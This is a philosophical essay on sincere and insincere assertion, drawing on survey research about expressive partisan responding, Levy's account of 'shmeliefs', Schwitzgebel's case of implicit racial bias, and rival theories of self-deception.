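Even when nobody is threatening them, people profess beliefs they do not hold. After Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary claimed it had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs clearly showed a bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults within days of the claim and reported the results in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017) and in a 2018 journal article.

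All respondents saw an unlabelled photograph of each inauguration crowd. Half were asked to match the photographs to the inaugurations, and 41 per cent of Trump voters got this wrong, compared with 8 per cent of Clinton voters. Many of these mistakes could be honest, because someone who had never seen the pictures might assume the bigger crowd was Trump's.

The other half only had to say which photograph showed more people. Of those who said they had voted for Trump, 15 per cent chose the one with the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of nonvoters. Carelessness probably explains a few wrong answers in every group, but not why Trump voters gave so many more. Schaffner and Luks conclude that some Trump voters knowingly gave a false answer to support their side, which political scientists call expressive responding.

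The true share of Trump voters willing to do this might be higher than 15 per cent, because those who did not recognise the photographs could not know which answer would support Trump. But about 85 per cent gave the right answer, including some who must have known that it was awkward for him.

Anyone can check the photographs, so these respondents could hardly have hoped to deceive the researchers about the crowds. Pentangeli's audience also knew he was lying. The respondents also resemble a football fan who sees his own defender trip an opponent and shouts "Never a penalty!" The shout is insincere as a judgement about the foul but sincere as a show of support for the team. Similarly, a voter who gives the wrong answer about the photographs misreports what he sees but may accurately reveal his loyalty to Trump.

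Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated Schaffner and Luks's study more than two years after the inauguration. Unlike Schaffner and Luks, they registered their plans in advance. They found the same effect, but smaller. Dolan (2024) reports in *Expressive responding* that they collected data from 1,018 people in October 2019, and that strongly committed Republicans were more likely to choose the wrong photograph than those who only leaned Republican.

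People who chose the wrong photograph were also more likely to agree that Obama is the Antichrist. They may have been expressing hostility to Obama both times, or some may have been joking or clicking carelessly throughout the survey. The study also could not test whether Democrats do the same thing, because the right answer suited them.

Dolan mentions a related finding from Florida. Many Trump supporters there repeated Trump's criticisms of postal voting but kept voting by post, and misreported how they had voted. Some may have misremembered, though this is less likely for people who voted by post every time.

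### Why paying for correct answers proves less

Few political claims are so obviously false that no honest person could accept them, so researchers can seldom use a test like the photographs. More often, they offer some respondents money for correct answers to factual questions and compare them with respondents who are offered nothing. Democrats and Republicans usually disagree less when they are offered money. The unpaid respondents may have been insincere, but there are other explanations.

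People may answer differently when paid for correct answers because the money makes them think harder. Suppose a woman who dislikes the president is asked whether crime has risen. She reasons that the government is doing badly, so crime has probably risen, and says yes. If she were offered a dollar for a correct answer, she might also recall a news report that burglaries had fallen, and say no. Her first answer was hasty and biased, but she accepted it as true, so it was sincere. Payment may also lead some people to look up the answer.

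Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, points out that respondents may also report what they think the experimenter regards as true. A man who is convinced that the government fakes its unemployment figures can earn the money by giving the official figure, so the payment leads him to replace a sincere answer with an insincere one. None of these explanations works for the photographs, because nobody was paying for correct answers and respondents only had to look at them.

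Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalysed 44 American studies that had used payment, list experiments, requests for honesty and other methods to reduce expressive responding. On average, these methods shrank the measured gap between the parties by about a quarter. The insincere share of partisan disagreement could be smaller or larger than that, because some of the reduction may come from respondents thinking harder, and some insincere respondents may not have changed their answers.

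Graham also found that the effect was no larger among people with stronger party loyalties or more education. This is surprising if people choose answers to support their party, since the most loyal should do so most and the best educated should know which answers help. It also differs from what Ross and Levy found among Republicans, so Ross and Levy's result may not apply beyond the photographs.

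Other evidence suggests that many partisan claims are sincere. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who confidently believed Trump won the 2020 election tended to keep believing it, which is unusual for political falsehoods. They think expressive responding is common on some questions and absent on others. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman review the research and conclude that evidence of insincere answers on divisive political matters is limited. The photographs show that partisans sometimes say things they do not believe, but are a poor guide to how often this happens when the truth is less obvious.

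### Levy's explanations of strange beliefs

Some people tell researchers that the Earth is flat or that senior Democrats abuse kidnapped children. Levy thinks no single explanation covers all such reports. Some come from partisans supporting their side, as with the photographs, and others from trolls, who give outrageous answers for fun. The blogger Scott Alexander jokingly suggested that about 4 per cent of people will say yes to any question, even whether lizardmen rule the world. Levy doubts the figure is constant. In *Too humble for words* (2023), he suggests that Republicans may troll psychologists when they think a survey is trying to make their side look irrational.

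Many survey respondents make up an answer on the spot. Someone who has never heard the claim that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia may ask herself whether it is the sort of thing Clinton would do, and answer accordingly. She may even take the question as evidence for the claim, assuming nobody would ask unless it had some basis. She then reports an opinion she has only just formed and may not hold a week later.

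Levy also thinks that people sincerely hold many of the strange beliefs they profess. Philosophers sometimes doubt this because these people rarely act on the beliefs or give them up when they meet contrary evidence. But people can treat ordinary beliefs the same way if those beliefs are vague or complicated. Many people who believe in evolution would think less of a politician who rejected it, yet would not notice when a claim about viruses conflicted with the theory. They leave the details to scientists, much as Catholics may leave the doctrine of the Trinity to theologians. Someone who trusts a conspiracy theorist can likewise leave the details to him.

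This defence fails when it is obvious what a belief requires. Anyone who really thought politicians were holding children captive would have an urgent reason to rescue them, yet most people who profess to believe this don't try. Levy thinks some of them are sincere but have mistaken something they imagine for something they believe. He calls this state a "shmelief".

On his account, shmeliefs begin as play. Conspiracy theories make exciting stories. QAnon says that Trump is secretly fighting a child-abusing elite, and its followers can solve puzzles and see themselves as heroes. Some become so absorbed that they forget they are playing. Children at a pretend tea party return to reality at once if an adult actually bites into a play-dough biscuit. Followers of a conspiracy theory rarely face such a clear test, because the theory predicts that the authorities will deny everything, and fellow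 enthusiasts keep the story going.

Levy also explains why people keep making such claims even after reflecting on them. A woman who says that the Covid vaccine is meant to kill people may stop and ask herself whether she really believes it. She thinks instead that drug companies have manipulated trials and are making a great deal of money from vaccines. She does believe this, and has some evidence for it, so she feels reassured and goes back to the more exciting claim.

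If sincerity requires assent, these answers compare as follows.

| Answer | What the respondent consciously takes to be true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A Trump voter says that the smaller crowd is the larger one | The other crowd is larger | Insincere |
| A troll says that lizardmen rule the world | They do not | Insincere |
| Someone forms an opinion about Clinton and uranium on the spot | The answer she gives, at least for the moment | Sincere |
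| Someone repeats a claim because she trusts the person who made it | The claim | Sincere |
| Someone mistakes an imagined plot for one she believes in | Perhaps only a milder claim | Depends on what assent is |

The third verdict assumes that the respondent judges whether the claim is true. If she ticks the box that looks most likely without considering that question, she does not assent to anything, and is more like someone reciting a creed while only half paying attention.

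The two accounts of assent lead to different conclusions about the last case. Mellor holds that assenting to a claim is believing that one believes it. The woman who talks about the deadly vaccine does believe that she believes it, so on his account she is sincere. If assent instead means consciously taking the claim to be true, she may assent only to the milder claim about drug companies. She would then fall short of sincerity without knowing it, though "insincere" again seems too harsh. Declan Smithies could deny that the case is possible as Levy describes it, because he holds that if she feels convinced that the vaccine is meant to kill people, she believes it.

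It is also hard to tell a shmelief from a real belief that someone holds weakly or follows inconsistently. Levy counts some of the people who invaded the US Capitol in January 2021 as shmelievers about the stolen election, and argues that they sacrificed too much to have been insincere. But one would expect the same sacrifices from people who really believed the election was stolen. The stability that Graham and Yair found cannot settle the matter, since Levy expects shmeliefs to be fairly stable too. He can say that these people acted on a real belief at the core of the shmelief, such as a general distrust of officials, but it is not obvious that distrust alone would have led them to invade the Capitol.

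Levy suggests that telling shmelievers "You don't really believe that" might work better than fact-checking, by reminding them that they are playing a game. A partisan who chose the wrong photograph already knows that she doesn't believe her answer, and a person who sincerely believes that the Earth is flat would probably just be offended.

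## What does a person believe who sincerely says one thing and acts on another?

Some people fail to live by what they say even when they aren't supporting a side or absorbed in a game. Schwitzgebel's example is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She often argues for this sincerely. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her, and a clever remark surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one. This bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than that a white one is.

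Juliet may know all this about herself, and may try to correct it by reading black students' comments especially generously, though this sometimes turns into condescension. So, unlike self-deceived people, she need not have a motive for hiding her reactions from herself.

Does Juliet believe that the races are equally intelligent? Philosophers have answered yes, no, both, sometimes, and sort of.

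### Belief as considered judgement

Intellectualists hold that sincerely endorsing a proposition on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it, so they would say Juliet believes what she sincerely says. The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a principle of this kind, on which normal speakers who sincerely assent to a sentence on reflection believe what it says. Intellectualism predicts well what Juliet will say in a debate or conclude when she thinks carefully, but her grading needs some other explanation.

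The main argument for intellectualism is that beliefs respond to evidence. Juliet formed her view by reading studies and would presumably change it if they had found something different, whereas her reactions to students continue whatever she reads. Aaron Zimmerman adds that it would be odd to criticize Juliet as ignorant or to explain the case for racial equality to her, since she knows it better than most of her critics.

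Schwitzgebel replies that only some of the usual criticisms are inappropriate. We can still criticise Juliet for her biased assumptions about students, and we would hesitate to praise her for deep egalitarian convictions. He also thinks intellectualists exaggerate how differently judgements and reactions respond to evidence. Juliet's judgement is connected to her liberal politics, and many liberals would be slow to give it up if contrary evidence appeared.

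In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne describes a teenager who says he needn't work hard to get a good job. He might change his mind if his friends told him otherwise, but not if his parents did. Automatic reactions can also respond to experience. Marley-Payne cites a study in which white students with a black roommate became less implicitly biased over time.

In a commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, Schwitzgebel allows that intellectualists could still argue that considered judgements are *more* responsive to evidence than automatic reactions. That may well be true, but a difference of degree is a weak reason to count only the judgements as beliefs.

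A related argument is that people can combine their beliefs with almost any others to draw conclusions. Levy thinks that implicit attitudes combine with other beliefs only in some cases, so he calls them "patchy endorsements" and denies that they are beliefs. Marley-Payne answers that conscious beliefs are patchy too. For example, many people cannot think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", although they can immediately spell "deny". And an employer who rejects an application because of the applicant's name seems to be relying on a background belief about which names are common among black people. The employer could be making an inference, though a chain of associations from the name to a stereotype might have the same result.

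### Automatic reactions that are not beliefs

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) introduces a state called alief to explain reactions like Juliet's without treating them as beliefs. An alief links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, and something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets off all three together. Gendler's first example is a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but many are terrified. Gendler describes part of what they alieve as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

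Gendler argues that these visitors do not doubt that the glass is safe and have not forgotten that it is strong. A parent who had to cross a glass bridge to rescue a child would cross it, fully certain that it was safe, and would still shudder.

An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin suggests that reading the name of a poison can set off such a reaction even when the word "not" comes before it. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then labelled the bottles themselves, one as "sucrose, table sugar" and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened with sugar from the second bottle. Gendler thinks they neither believed nor imagined that it contained poison, since they had labelled it "not poison".

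On this view, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Further reading would probably do little to change her reactions, while new experiences might gradually change her associations. If the sugar experiment's result applies here, telling herself that black students are *not* less able might even bring the stereotype to mind.

In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Schwitzgebel accepts that someone trembling on a glass floor believes it is solid, but he thinks Juliet's case is different. The trembling visitor doesn't go on to reason as if the floor were weak, whereas Juliet concludes that one essay is poor and that another applicant is less able, and she may consciously judge these things to be true. Such conclusions seem to come from something like a belief, so alief seems to explain the glass floor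 better than it explains Juliet.

### Belief as what guides action

David Hunter, whose view Schwitzgebel discusses, would say that Juliet does not believe in racial equality. He thinks that people can have "alienated" beliefs, which they judge to be false, just as a smoker can want a cigarette while disowning the desire. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, although she rejects this belief whenever she considers it.

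This answer predicts her grading and her surprise in class. Schwitzgebel says that if forced to choose, he would pick it over intellectualism, because her students and colleagues mostly have to deal with her everyday behaviour. But it doesn't predict that openly racist remarks will shock her. It also gives no weight to her best assessment of the evidence, which affects some of what she does.

Keith Frankish makes a similar point in another commentary on Marley-Payne. When Juliet remembers her view about equality, she may campaign for fairer grading rules and willingly follow them. When she isn't thinking about it, she may remark that a certain black student isn't very bright. Each attitude therefore influences both her words and her actions, and which one does so depends on whether she is reflecting at the time. Frankish concludes that she has two beliefs of different kinds. Marley-Payne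 also rejects intellectualism without treating Juliet's judgement as mere talk. On this account, any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action counts as a belief, including the one that guides what she says.

### Two beliefs in separate compartments

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, also think Juliet believes both things. On their representationalist view, the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, so people can have contradictory beliefs without noticing. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that it was parallel to a railway, and that the railway ran east to west. He had not put these beliefs together. On this account, an implicit racist uses the egalitarian belief for speech and conscious planning, while the racist belief guides less deliberate behaviour, such as crossing the street to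 avoid someone. Frankish's examples suggest that the two beliefs don't divide behaviour so neatly, but the account could accommodate them by letting each belief influence more kinds of behaviour.

The account also predicts what happens when the two beliefs meet. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people find evidence against their beliefs uncomfortable and relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest. In a 1959 experiment, participants turned knobs, which they found very boring, and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell other people that the task was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked it more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie but $1 did not, so the participants paid $1 avoided thinking badly of themselves by coming to believe that the task was fun and that they had not lied. If this is right,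 people can come to hold a view because they have stated it insincerely.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the theory to a mother who suspects that her son smokes marijuana but cannot admit it. In their view, she relieves the discomfort of her conflicting beliefs by condemning a friend whose child smokes it. By the same reasoning, Juliet might judge a colleague's racism unusually harshly just after showing her own.

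Schwitzgebel thinks it is confusing to say that Juliet believes both things unless we add how she acts like an egalitarian and how she does not. Once we have added this, he thinks we learn nothing useful from also saying that her beliefs contradict each other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that we learn what her mind has stored. But Schwitzgebel points out that storing a representation is not enough for believing it, since the early stages of vision use representations that nobody believes. A belief must also be connected to the rest of a person's thinking. If each of Juliet's representations is only partly connected, it may be unclear whether she believes either.

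### Confidence that changes with the situation

Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests that some people who seem to act against their beliefs have briefly changed their minds. Rowbottom's main illustration is Kaipeng, a soldier whom Schwitzgebel invented. Stoic philosophy has persuaded Kaipeng that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield. Let *p* be "Death is bad" and *r* be "Death is imminent", and let D(*p* | *r*) be Kaipeng's confidence in *p* when he takes *r* to be true. Rowbottom supposes that

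D(*p* | *r*) = 0.9 and D(*p* | not *r*) = 0.1.

In the barracks, Kaipeng thinks that death is far off, and he is only 10 per cent confident that it is bad. On the battlefield, he comes to believe it is near, and his confidence jumps to 90 per cent. This is irrational if the nearness of death is no evidence about whether it is bad, but it would explain why he trembles. A change of mood could have the same effect without any new information, since the noise and smoke might frighten him and the fear might directly raise his confidence.

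Juliet's confidence in racial equality might similarly fall whenever she meets a black student. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to say what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Rowbottom replies that her confidence changes only when something triggers it, so she can have a definite opinion while mowing.

Schwitzgebel also objects that Juliet can judge that the races are equal at the same moment she has a racist reaction, for instance when she agrees with the conclusion of a black student's essay on racial equality but undervalues the essay. Rowbottom suggests that her confidence may fluctuate too quickly for anyone to notice, or that she may be wrong about how confident she is. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, Rowbottom thinks people judge the strength of their beliefs by imagining how they would act, and that they often imagine this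 wrongly.

These replies make the view harder to refute, but harder to test. One test would be to offer Juliet bets on what a large study of race and intelligence will find, with a black student in the room for some of them. If her confidence shifts, she should accept worse odds when the student is absent. If she has a steady belief and a contrary alief, the odds she accepts should stay about the same, unless the alief also affects how she bets. Rowbottom claims only that shifting is one possible explanation, and would prefer it mainly where a person's information or emotional state changes a lot. That describes Kaipeng better than Juliet, who may be calmly marking essays in her office.

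### Neither believing nor failing to believe

Schwitzgebel's own answer builds on his view that a belief is a cluster of dispositions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of believing that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this will readily say so and object when others deny it, and will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

Someone can believe that the ice is thin without showing all of these dispositions. A skater may fail to warn others because the sun is blinding him and he cannot see them, or because he is malicious and wants to watch them fall in. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions, and they are no evidence that the skater lacks the belief. But we cannot excuse every exception, or we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Some people must therefore have only some of the dispositions, and there is no exact point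 at which they have enough to count as believing.

We already describe other traits this way. If a woman is scrupulously honest except about her love life, we can say what she is honest about without deciding whether she is an honest person. Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is similarly in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. A single figure for her confidence would not describe her well either. A person who was 60 per cent confident might hesitate in every setting, whereas Juliet is sure in a debate and biased in her office.

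A simple answer may still be good enough for some purposes. Someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality. A black student warning another about Juliet's classes can fairly say that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. *Alief or belief?* (Albahari 2013) likewise proposes a contextual approach to ascribing beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks a full description should list Juliet's dispositions and add nothing more.

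Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that such a list leaves Juliet's behaviour unexplained. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it. Similarly, they argue, a disposition to underrate black students cannot cause a low grade until something happens in Juliet's mind, such as the activation of a stored representation. If representations cause her behaviour, they think we should identify beliefs with representations.

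Schwitzgebel could accept that stored representations produce the dispositions but insist that "belief" refers to the whole pattern of dispositions. Crane and Farkas (2022) observe in *The Limits of the Doxastic* that the in-between, fragmentation and alief views all assume that some psychological structure explains these mismatches. The remaining dispute is whether a belief is part of that structure or the pattern it produces. Psychologists who want to change how Juliet grades need to know about the structure, but a student choosing a class mostly needs to know the pattern.

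### A demanding notion of belief

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that when judgement and conduct conflict, the facts do not settle how to use the word "belief", so we should choose the more useful notion. He compares this with deciding whether a hypothetical conscious robot counts as a person, where the answer partly expresses what we value.

He recommends a demanding notion of belief, on which people fully believe something only if they also live accordingly. "Belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so he thinks it should refer to the most important thing it could plausibly mean. To him, how people generally act and react matters more than what they endorse on reflection, which he suggests calling "judgement".

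He also objects that calling Juliet a believer would imply that what she says matters more than how she lives, narrow philosophy's attention to the intellectual side of life, and make it too easy for people to think well of themselves. If belief were just considered judgement, Juliet could find out what she believes by considering whether the races are equal, much as Gareth Evans suggested for beliefs about a third world war. On the demanding notion, she would also have to look at the grades she gives.

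Gendler instead keeps the intellectualist use of "belief" and draws attention to aliefs. Schwitzgebel does not object to this in principle, but he guesses that philosophers will pay more attention to conduct if their word for belief already includes it.

Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones also worry that telling Juliet she doesn't really believe in equality may make her defensive. She might be readier to change if told, "Of course you believe in equality, but look at these reactions." Schwitzgebel thinks the evidence on which approach works better is mixed, and notes that we can call her attitude mixed without flatly denying that she has the belief. Marley-Payne adds that we should consider the people the bias affects, who may find it easier to organise against it if they can describe it as a discriminatory belief.

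Schwitzgebel's argument supports using the word "believe" in a certain way, but it cannot show what is going on in Juliet's mind. It also depends on his claim that a person's overall conduct matters more than their considered judgement. Someone may reasonably reject that claim if they think Juliet's careful conclusions are more truly hers than habits she picked up from her surroundings.

### Can she be sincere without fully believing it?

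By Searle's condition, these views give different verdicts on Juliet.

| View | What Juliet believes | What we should expect | Is she sincere by Searle's condition when she says the races are equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectualism, with alief | The races are equal | Argument leaves her reactions much as they were | Yes |
| Belief is what she acts on | They are not equal | Her everyday conduct fits inequality | No |
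| Separate compartments | Both | Discomfort when the two beliefs meet | Yes |
| Shifting confidence | It depends on the situation | She becomes less sure of equality when she meets a black student | Yes in a debate, perhaps not in front of the student |
| In between | Neither, fully | No simple answer predicts her conduct everywhere | No clear answer |

Yet Juliet's sincerity seems much clearer than her beliefs. She has examined the evidence, reached a conclusion and reported it honestly. Schwitzgebel therefore rejects the assumption that sincerity requires belief in what one asserts. He suggests that sincere assertion may require only judgement, or fewer dispositions than belief does, but leaves the question open. The first suggestion fits the view that sincere speakers assent to what they say.

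Juliet also raises a difficulty for Mellor, who thinks that sincere speakers must believe that they believe what they say. Suppose reading Schwitzgebel persuades her that she does not fully believe in racial equality. She can still tell a class that the races are equally intelligent and seem as sincere as before. She might add, "but I don't fully believe it". This resembles Moore's absurd sentence, but from her it sounds like a confession. Mellor could reply that she now means something more demanding by "believe" than he did, and that she still has the belief in his sense.

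The question "Do *you* believe that the races are equal?" is harder for her to answer. Schwitzgebel observes that people usually ask this to find out what someone would assert, so "kind of" would give them the wrong idea. But a black student deciding whether to take her class wants to know how she will treat him. If she knows about her grading and simply says yes, she reports her judgement honestly but may still mislead him. On Eriksson's stricter account of sincerity, she ought to mention the grading too.

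### From beliefs to values

Schwitzgebel uses himself as an example of a similar conflict over values. He says he values family over work, and when he thinks about it, being a good father seems far more important than writing a few more essays. But he leaves for work early, comes home late, and is more elated by his growing prestige than by his son's successes at school. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, he thinks the best answer is "kind of".

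Much of this account of belief also applies to values. Valuing something seems to involve many dispositions, and a person can have some without the others, so someone can sincerely state a value and only partly live by it. Schwitzgebel adds that such attitudes change slowly. Someone who learns that his department has a new head will usually start taking his questions to the right office at once, but putting family first takes sustained effort. Saying that family comes first is therefore partly a commitment, like a spendthrift's resolution to value thrift.

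But values can conflict in ways that beliefs cannot. If the races are equally intelligent, Juliet's low expectations are mistaken. A man who values both his family and his work has made no such mistake, even if he cannot give both the attention they deserve. He need not be in between valuing his family and not valuing it, since he may value it a great deal and value his work more. His late nights at the office are also weaker evidence of his values than Juliet's biased grades are of her beliefs, because he may be working late to pay for his children's education.

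The main argument for intellectualism is also less convincing for values. Juliet formed her judgement by weighing evidence about intelligence, which counts in its favour. People can also weigh reasons for caring about something, but concluding that a brother deserves love is not enough to make someone love him.

Schwitzgebel's example also moves from valuing family to believing that family is more important, but a person can do either without the other. A man could believe this in every way Schwitzgebel requires, arguing for it, advising his friends accordingly and feeling ashamed of his own priorities, and still care more about his work. People can also care about things they think are worthless. Even a complete account of what someone believes about a value would not settle whether they hold it.

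## How does self-deception separate what people avow from what guides them?

Unlike Juliet, many people have a motive for hiding their reactions from themselves. A man who would hate to be a coward has a reason to misread the evidence that he is one, and he may call himself brave while his conduct suggests that he knows better. Self-deception is a motivated failure to recognise something about the world or oneself despite having sufficient evidence. Philosophers disagree about what self-deceived people are doing when they say the comforting thing, including whether they believe it.

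### Playing both deceiver and victim

When one person deliberately deceives another, the deceiver usually knows the truth and the victim does not. If self-deception works the same way, one person has to play both parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes William, who has deceived himself into thinking he will be the next Marcel Proust. As the deceiver, William must believe that he won't be, and as the victim he must believe that he will. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, calls this the static puzzle. A second, dynamic puzzle is how William could carry out his plan, since he has to know what he is doing, but a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

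Some philosophers solve both puzzles by spreading the deception over time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), an official destroys the records of her illegal dealings and plants false entries in her diary. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten doing this, and the diary convinces her that she is innocent. This seems possible, but people usually deceive themselves much faster. Also, by the time the official denies wrongdoing, she is just mistaken, and her conduct need not conflict with what she says.

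Donald Davidson held that self-deceivers have two contradictory beliefs at once but keep them apart. William can believe that he will be the next Proust and also believe that he will not, as long as he never combines the two into a single contradictory belief. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were also separate, but Lewis had no motive for keeping them apart. William's low opinion of his talent moves him to form the flattering one. Davidson denied that this makes William two agents. He compared the self-deceiver's mind to "a brain suffering from a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy". On this account, William's boast expresses a real belief, but he also has the opposite belief and does not avow it.

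Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, objects that if one part of the mind deceives another, the self has not deceived itself. This objection is more persuasive against accounts in which the parts really are like agents. But the less Davidson's divided mind resembles two people, the harder it is to see how William could carry out a plan to deceive himself.

Psychologists have looked for direct evidence that people hold two contradictory beliefs. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim had people listen to recorded voices, sometimes including their own. Some listeners did not recognise themselves but still showed the skin responses that usually accompany recognition. Mele replies that a bodily reaction need not amount to a belief. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the listeners may have registered only that the voice was familiar.

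*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. When researchers asked him whether a target was present, he denied seeing those on his left, but he answered much faster than when there was no target. He had apparently noticed the target and realised there was no point in searching elsewhere. This is good evidence that a denial can coexist with some recognition of the truth. It is weaker evidence about William, because the patient had brain damage and may not have had any motive for his denials.

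### A belief produced by a wish

Mele thinks the puzzles arise only because philosophers model self-deception on deliberate deception. In one of his examples, Sid wants his classmate Roz to love him. She refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, and he decides that she is playing hard to get. Sid never has to intend to fool himself or believe that Roz doesn't love him. His wish affects how he reads the evidence, and he ends up believing what he wants to.

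An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda shows how this might happen. Seventy-five women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated in its advanced stages with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced than light consumers. When the reported danger was modest, the difference between the women disappeared. The threatened women may have looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully, but neither explanation requires them to have believed its claim first.

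Mele proposes four conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that *p*.

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats evidence about *p* in a way that their motives bias.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has supports not-*p* better than *p*.

On this account, the avowal expresses an ordinary belief that was formed in a faulty way. If Sid says that Roz loves him, he is mistaken, but he is as sincere as anyone else who holds a false belief.

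The account needs to explain why people do not believe everything they would like to be true. Mele answers that this depends on how much each kind of error would harm them. Parents whose son has been accused of treason would suffer greatly if they wrongly concluded that he was guilty, so they demand a lot of evidence before they do. The intelligence agents who work for the son might die if they wrongly concluded that he was innocent, so they are harder to reassure, even if they also hope he is innocent. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez replies that people do not always deceive themselves when an error would do them little harm. That seems right, though few theories of belief can predict every case.

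Krstić objects instead that Sid has misled himself by mistake, and that misleading someone by mistake is not deceiving them. Krstić would count Sid's behaviour as deceptive only if its function was to mislead. This objection affects whether Sid counts as a self-deceiver, but not whether he believes what he says.

### Avowals without belief

Sid seems comfortable with his belief, but many self-deceivers seem under strain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, because she "knows" she got everything right. She hurries away when her teacher tries to talk to her, and an email headed "your class performance" fills her with dread. Several philosophers think Ellen knows she is doing badly, so they need to explain why she says otherwise.

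Robert Audi, in a commentary on Mele's article, says that self-deceivers sincerely avow *p*, or are disposed to, while knowing or truly believing at some level that *p* is false. Audi thinks a readiness to avow something sincerely is much of what it takes to believe it, but not all, so someone can sincerely say she is doing well without believing it. He also argues that biased thinking is not enough for self-deception. Suppose a man wants to believe that a mechanical fault caused a plane crash. While looking for people who agree, he happens to meet someone who gives him a plausible argument that it was a bomb. He accepts the argument, although his evidence as a whole favours a mechanical fault, which was in fact the cause. His motives have led him to a false belief, but he is at ease with it, and Audi thinks he is simply mistaken, not self-deceived.

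Funkhouser (2005) argues in *Do the self-deceived get what they want?* that self-deception ends in a false belief about what one believes. On this view, Ellen avoids her teacher because she believes she is doing badly, but she confidently says she is doing well because she believes that she believes it. The jealous husband who vouches for his wife may be in the same position. On Mellor's view of assent, this kind of self-deceiver assents to a claim she does not believe.

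Gendler proposes in *Self-Deception as Pretense* (2007) that the self-deceived person engages in make-believe. Ellen imagines that she is doing well, often while believing that she is not. The pretence guides much of what she does, and unlike an actor playing a good student, she may not know that she is pretending, because the pretence is vivid enough to seem like belief when she looks into her own mind. Levy similarly describes people who mistake imaginings for beliefs, although his conspiracy theorists seek excitement more than comfort. Wei (2020), in *The role of pretense in the process of self-deception*, agrees that pretence has a part in self-deception but argues that Gendler's account needs revision.

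Kent Bach, another of Mele's commentators, thinks self-deception depends less on what people believe than on what they avoid thinking. Someone who believes she is failing will normally think so whenever the subject comes up. Ellen prevents this by explaining away the evidence, turning her attention elsewhere, or filling her mind with reassuring thoughts, such as the memory of a question she answered well. She need not believe she is doing well, as long as she has the thoughts she would have if she did believe it and mostly avoids the opposite ones. This explains why self-deception takes continuing effort, while Sid could make up his mind about Roz and never think about it again.

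### Self-deceived or self-deluded?

Funkhouser would say that Sid is self-deluded and Ellen is self-deceived. Both make confident claims against the evidence, so we can only tell them apart by what they do. Sid goes on courting Roz as if she loved him. Ellen avoids exactly the places where she would find out the truth, which suggests that she already has some idea where it is. Funkhouser thinks self-deceivers want to believe something but don't manage to believe it. Sid does believe what he wanted to, so he is wrong about Roz, while Ellen is wrong about her own mind.

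The distinction helps us work out what an avowal reveals. Sid's statement about Roz shows what he believes and helps us predict how he will behave. Ellen's statement shows what she thinks she believes, and we would predict her behaviour better by ignoring it.

It is less clear that people are self-deceived only if their conduct reveals a hidden belief. One objection is that people who know the truth and only say or pretend otherwise hardly seem deceived. They may be avoiding a painful subject, which the philosopher John Longeway calls escapism. This objection is a bigger problem for Audi and Gendler than for Funkhouser, whose self-deceiver has a false belief about herself.

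Another objection is that conduct like Ellen's is weak evidence of a hidden belief. Mele discusses Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who says she does not have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters. He thinks she may believe what she says but see a significant chance that she is wrong. A will takes only an afternoon to arrange, so it is worth making even if the chance of dying soon is 10 per cent. Ellen might likewise dread her teacher's email because she suspects it contains bad news.

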